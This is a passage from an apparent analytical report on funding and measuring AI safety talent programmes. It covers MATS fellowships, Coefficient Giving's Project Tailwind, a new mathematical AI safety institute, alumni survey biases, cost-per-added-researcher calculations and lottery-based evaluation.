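This would solve the engineer's money problem, but the engineer might not get in. MATS wants people with a substantial body of work, and says that even its track for people new to safety is meant for those with research experience. A machine-learning professor or a senior industry researcher is a more likely candidate.

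The MATS Residency will take up to 30 people a year. Paying 30 residents for a full year at the middle of the pay range would cost $6.6 million, enough to cover stipends for about 340 ordinary fellows. If the field is short of supervisors, the residents may still be a better use of the money because they can work alone, especially if some later supervise junior researchers. But the Residency attracts people who want to pursue their own ideas, and not all of them will want to manage others.

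Residents also have progress reviews, typically every 12 weeks, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The reviews should do little harm if they only provide advice, but residents who think their jobs depend on them may start choosing projects that show results in three months, even if they have two years of funding.

Research managers can come from careers outside research. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) calls for two to five years of experience, which can be in project management, people management or mentoring. If a manager costs $150,000 a year and frees a supervisor to guide four juniors instead of two, each additional place costs $75,000 a year. Few programmes train people for this job, since most fellowships select for research skill.

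Hiring an engineer from an IT consultancy for 1,000 hours would cost $45,000 to $350,000 at the prices Schons and colleagues found, and the team would still need somebody to direct the work.

### Reaching people in more countries

About half of MATS fellows are international, according to MATS. This figure is a weak measure of access for people from poorer countries, because it counts a Canadian with rich parents the same as a Kenyan whose parents aren't rich.

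Some funders now pay for work outside the usual centres. Through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Applications closed on 23 October, with final decisions due within eight weeks. Its examples of such countries, including Germany, Japan and Singapore, are all rich, though it says it is open to others. Astralis also funds the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

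The Foresight Institute, which has hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, has added a small community centre in Cape Town. But when it invited applications this autumn for grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000, it strongly preferred people who would work in person in San Francisco or Berlin. The new centre may therefore help researchers in Cape Town find colleagues without giving them much access to funding.

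A centre in Nairobi or São Paulo could save its students the cost of moving, but it would need to help them find work afterwards, perhaps in remote jobs or at local universities. If most graduates have to emigrate, the centre has widened access mainly for people who can get visas. The funder should publish how many graduates stayed, how many left and how many found no safety work.

Courses for women pose a different measurement problem, because the main headcounts and surveys don't record gender. If 30 women complete a course, that shows demand for it. To learn whether the course brought more women into research, the organisers would need to know how many of the 30 later took fellowships or jobs, and how many similar women did so without taking the course.

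University posts can keep people near home, but they are often short. PrincInt, a research organisation that works on the theory of AI, advertised two-year posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. AI Forge, the American government programme, awards universities about $1.5 million for only one year, which is too short to fund a whole doctorate. Public money can also support groups outside universities. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British government research agency ARIA, lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, some at universities and some elsewhere.

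### Project Tailwind and the search for founders

Many people who complete fellowships will need jobs that don't exist yet. Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities it would like to fund have no significant project working on them, mainly because nobody promising applies to start one.

In September it launched Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* to find what it calls "philanthropic founders", people who will build organisations that markets won't pay for. It is using talent scouts and offering a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving offers three sizes of funding:

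- $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team
- $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months, to launch an organisation
- $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional new team or an organisation with a strong record

Tailwind founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, and can apply for the next stage early if the work goes well, so people without savings can afford to take part. But someone who left an AI company to do so would still give up unvested shares, and Coefficient thinks employees of these companies are among those who could do more good by starting their own projects.

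If each employee of a new organisation costs $400,000 a year, including computing and management, a $20 million grant spent over three years would create about 17 jobs. Creating 1,000 jobs would cost $400 million a year and take about 60 organisations of this size. Coefficient Giving could conceivably pay for that. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder is on track to commit over $1 billion this year to technical safety, security and field-building. Finding 60 people who can each run a research organisation looks much harder.

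Tailwind could also worsen the shortage of supervisors, because founders may leave juniors behind on their old teams and a new organisation may take a year to train anyone. Coefficient tells potential founders to talk first to people already working on the problem, and says it will consider funding a new team at an existing organisation instead.

The scouts and referral rewards will probably bring in people whom somebody in the field already knows. The public call should reach others, but Coefficient doesn't expect to answer everyone and automatically rejects submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated. Such systems make mistakes, and could reject a good proposal because its author used AI to polish their English. Coefficient could check a random sample of the rejected submissions by hand.

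Tailwind's shortest grants last nine months, so there can't be useful results before the middle of 2027. BlueDot's smaller Incubator Week has a longer record. It brings would-be founders to San Francisco for five days and offers up to $200,000 to those it backs. The 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders, an average of about $200,000 each. One or two successful teams could account for most of that, and some participants might have raised the money without the course.

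### An institute for mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI. In September he instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Coefficient approved the first $10 million 12 days after its first conversation about the idea.

Tsimerman thinks that nobody yet has the ideas needed to make a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on such problems. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will run seminars and working groups to bring newcomers up to date quickly. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that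 the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives its hiring targets as 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 for September 2027. If each one costs $200,000 a year, the initial grant covers the first stage easily but not a full year of the second:

- 30 people for half a year: 30 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $3 million
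- 100 people for a year: 100 × $200,000 = $20 million

Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that the institute is looking for more donors.

The institute should have little trouble finding candidates. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes senior academics who fear that AI will take over their work and want to know what to do instead. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July, many of whom were optimistic about their own research. But the institute needs only a hundred people, so it doesn't matter much whether most mathematicians are worried.

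The institute's effect on access will depend partly on what visiting faculty do after the semester. A professor who goes on to supervise doctoral students in safety could bring in several more people, funded by the university, whereas one who returns to number theory will have added half a year of safety research. The institute also plans to skip peer review when it would delay publication. Tsimerman says he would be "thrilled to be scooped", but a young mathematician who still needs a permanent job has to care more about credit.

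The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a shorter programme, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, which brought mathematicians to the subject for six weeks in late 2025. Comparing what the participants published in the two years before and the two years after it could help show whether they kept working on AI safety, and would cost very little.

### What programmes report about their graduates

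| Programme | Reported result |
|---|---|
| MATS | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% co-founded active AI safety start-ups |
| LASR Labs | 90% of former fellows went on to work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic's fellowship | More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work |

Anthropic's figure measures output during or after the fellowship, so it can't be compared with the other two. LASR's 90% isn't necessarily better than MATS's 80%, because LASR's "went on to work" could include people who have since left the field, while MATS counts people who are in it now. Chris Clay collected alumni data from several technical and governance programmes and also arrived at around 80%, but gave several reasons to doubt that figure.

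Missing replies can change such percentages a lot. Suppose a programme has 300 alumni, 240 answer its survey and 192 of those work in safety. The programme can truthfully report that 80% of respondents do. The true share for all 300 could be anywhere between:

- if none of the missing 60 work in safety: 192 ÷ 300 = 64%
- if all of them do: 252 ÷ 300 = 84%

The lower end is more plausible, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. A programme can look up the missing alumni on LinkedIn, but profiles go out of date, and employees of AI companies may not list their team. Alumni who describe their own work may also define "safety" too broadly, particularly if they liked the programme that is surveying them.

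The 10% figure also needs careful reading because it counts founders rather than organisations. If 30 of 300 alumni are founders and they work in teams of three, they have started ten organisations. MATS counts only active start-ups, so the figure leaves out founders whose organisations closed, including any who learned a lot from the failure and now do good work elsewhere.

Even a perfect survey couldn't show how many alumni owe their careers to MATS, since many of the people the programme selects would probably have done well without it. A programme that is better at selecting such people will have a higher placement rate, but that rate will show less about the programme's effect.

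### The cost of adding one researcher

A funder can estimate what it pays for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field:

cost per added researcher = cost per participant ÷ (share placed × share of those placed who would not otherwise have entered)

If a place costs $40,000, 80% of participants find safety work and half of those would not have found it without the programme, then each added researcher costs $40,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = $100,000. The 80% is similar to MATS's figure, but the 50% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column of the table also assumes that 70% of the added researchers are still in the field after three years.

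| Would not otherwise have entered | Cost per added researcher | Cost per added researcher still there after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | $143,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 | $286,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $714,000 |

The $100,000 and $500,000 results come from the same fellowship programme with the same placement rate. The fellowship seems good value at $100,000, since one researcher's salary in the field can exceed that amount each year, but at $500,000 a funder might prefer to hire two experienced engineers for a year.

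The $40,000 figure is too low for a technical place at MATS in 2027 if the fellow uses the full computing budget. Stipend and computing alone would then cost $67,200, which gives $168,000 per added researcher at 50% and $840,000 at 10%. About three quarters of fellows also continue for 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's announcement for summer 2026. Six months at the extension rate would add an average of $34,560 per original fellow and raise the 50% result to about $254,000. But fellows produce research during those months, so it would be unfair to count the whole sum as a training cost.

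A course can cost little per student and still cost as much per added researcher as a fellowship. If a course costs $500 per student and one student in 200 enters the field because of it, each added researcher costs $100,000, the same as in the first fellowship calculation. If one student in 50 does, the cost falls to $25,000. An organisation that runs courses should therefore put more effort into tracking what its students go on to do than into saving $50 on each.

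A selective programme can also add fewer researchers than one with a lower placement rate. Suppose two programmes cost the same. The first places 80% of its participants, but only 10% of those placed would not have entered the field without it, so it adds 8 researchers per 100 participants. The second accepts riskier applicants with unusual backgrounds and places only 30%, but half of those would not otherwise have entered, so it adds 15. A funder who compared placement rates would close the second programme, which would be a mistake unless the 8 were much better researchers than the 15.

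Some fellowship participants would have entered the field anyway, only later. Getting someone in a year sooner adds a year of research without adding a researcher, and this may be a large part of what the best fellowships do. Counting added years of work instead of added people would include this benefit and also reflect how long participants stay in the field.

### Objections to training more people

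A programme can widen access without lowering its standard. If it judges anonymous work samples before it looks at references, unknown applicants get a fair chance to show that they are good enough. Some people in the field worry that wider access will lower the quality of research, and weak researchers do take up scarce supervision. To test this, the programme can check whether the people it admits but would have rejected under the old method do worse than the others.

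Trainees may also use their new skills to build more powerful AI. Anthropic's fellowship has tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems as well as safety, so not all its graduates are safety researchers. The Residency at MATS accepts alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which suggests that some will join one when they can, though they may well join a safety team there. The effect of training people depends on where they would have worked otherwise. An engineer who leaves general AI development for safety adds to safety research and reduces general development, but a mathematician who comes to the Bay Area for safety and ends up training larger models adds to general development. A funder who worries about this should recruit more from AI companies and less from fields where few people would otherwise have worked on AI.

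A shortage of jobs is a stronger objection to training. If a graduate takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, the programme has changed who got the job without adding a researcher. If this is true of half the apparent additions, the cost per added researcher doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. One mathematician moving into safety reports that Resolution, one of Coefficient's new grantees, has stopped taking applications for its learning theory team because it already has too many. Training more theorists for that team would not help at present.

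Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, yet some posts attract hundreds of applicants. Both can be true if the projects lack founders and managers while most applicants are junior. In that case, the best response would be to train fewer beginners for those posts and spend more on people who can create new ones.

Long training may finish too late to be useful if AI systems soon do most research. Astralis thinks systems that can automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and possibly much sooner. Suppose human researchers can make a large difference for only three more years. Someone who spends three months on a fellowship and four months looking for a job would have 29 months left to work. If adding that researcher costs $100,000, each added year of work would cost about $41,000. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate would not finish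 in time, though doctoral students publish research before they graduate.

If the period is ten years instead of three, the doctorate leaves five years for independent research and probably produces more of the supervisors the field lacks. Nobody knows which period is right, so it seems sensible to spend most of the money on people who can contribute within a year, such as experienced engineers and research managers, and keep some for slower routes. Cancelling all long training would be a serious mistake if progress in AI turned out slower than people now expect.

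### What a funder should record

A funder can't tell whether access has widened by looking only at the people it funded. Besides the confidential question about savings, it should ask every applicant whether anyone depends on them financially and whether they need a visa. It can then follow people with little money through each stage, as in this invented example:

| Stage | All applicants | Under three months' savings | Share |
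|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Passed the skills test | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Received an offer | 40 | 11 | 28% |
| Accepted | 34 | 5 | 15% |
| In safety research two years later | 27 | 4 | 15% |

Here the skills test is fair to poorer applicants, but more than half of those who are offered places turn them down. A larger stipend or help with the months before and after might solve this. If poorer applicants' share had fallen at the test instead, the funder should have looked for people who had no time to prepare because they were working. The table leaves out people who never apply, so course organisers should also ask students who didn't go further why they stopped.

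Applicants can supply part of the comparison themselves. The Residency application briefly asks what they would do without a place. The question is useful and easy to ask, but applicants may guess which answer improves their chances. Some will say they would keep working on safety regardless, to prove their commitment, and others will say they would have to give it up. Asking after the decision, with a promise that the answer won't affect future applications, should produce more honest replies.

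The funder should also find out what happened to the people it rejected. It could contact all finalists after one, two and three years to ask who employs them, what they work on and how much of their time goes to safety. Paying 400 former applicants $50 each to reply would cost $20,000, half as much as one $40,000 fellowship. The funder should report how many accepted and how many rejected applicants replied, since those it rejected will be less inclined to help.

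Successful applicants were usually stronger to begin with, so even this comparison exaggerates the programme's effect. Choosing at random among borderline applicants would fix that. Reviewers would still admit the people they were sure about, reject those who were clearly unsuitable, and draw lots only for the rest. This is arguably fairer than letting a reviewer's tiredness or mood decide.

Suppose a funder draws lots among 100 borderline applicants and offers places to 50. Two years later, 80% of those with offers and 60% of the others work in safety. The programme seems to have added 20 percentage points, and at $40,000 a place each added researcher cost $200,000. But with so few people, chance makes the estimate very uncertain:

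| Applicants in the draw | Likely range of the effect | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 to 37.5 points | $107,000 to $1.6 million |
| 400 | 11 to 29 points | about $140,000 to $360,000 |

One programme would take years to collect 400 borderline applicants. Several programmes could do it in a year or two if they used the same questions and the same definition of safety work. They would also learn how many applicants rejected by one programme were accepted by another. Those applicants would make each programme's effect look small, even if fellowships as a whole made a large difference.

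A draw can't show whether successful applicants took jobs that the unsuccessful ones would otherwise have had. To find out, the funder should ask employers, before and after a programme expands, how long posts stay empty and whether they would have hired someone else. If the programme doubles and employers still fill the same number of posts, it has probably changed who gets into AI safety research without making the field larger.
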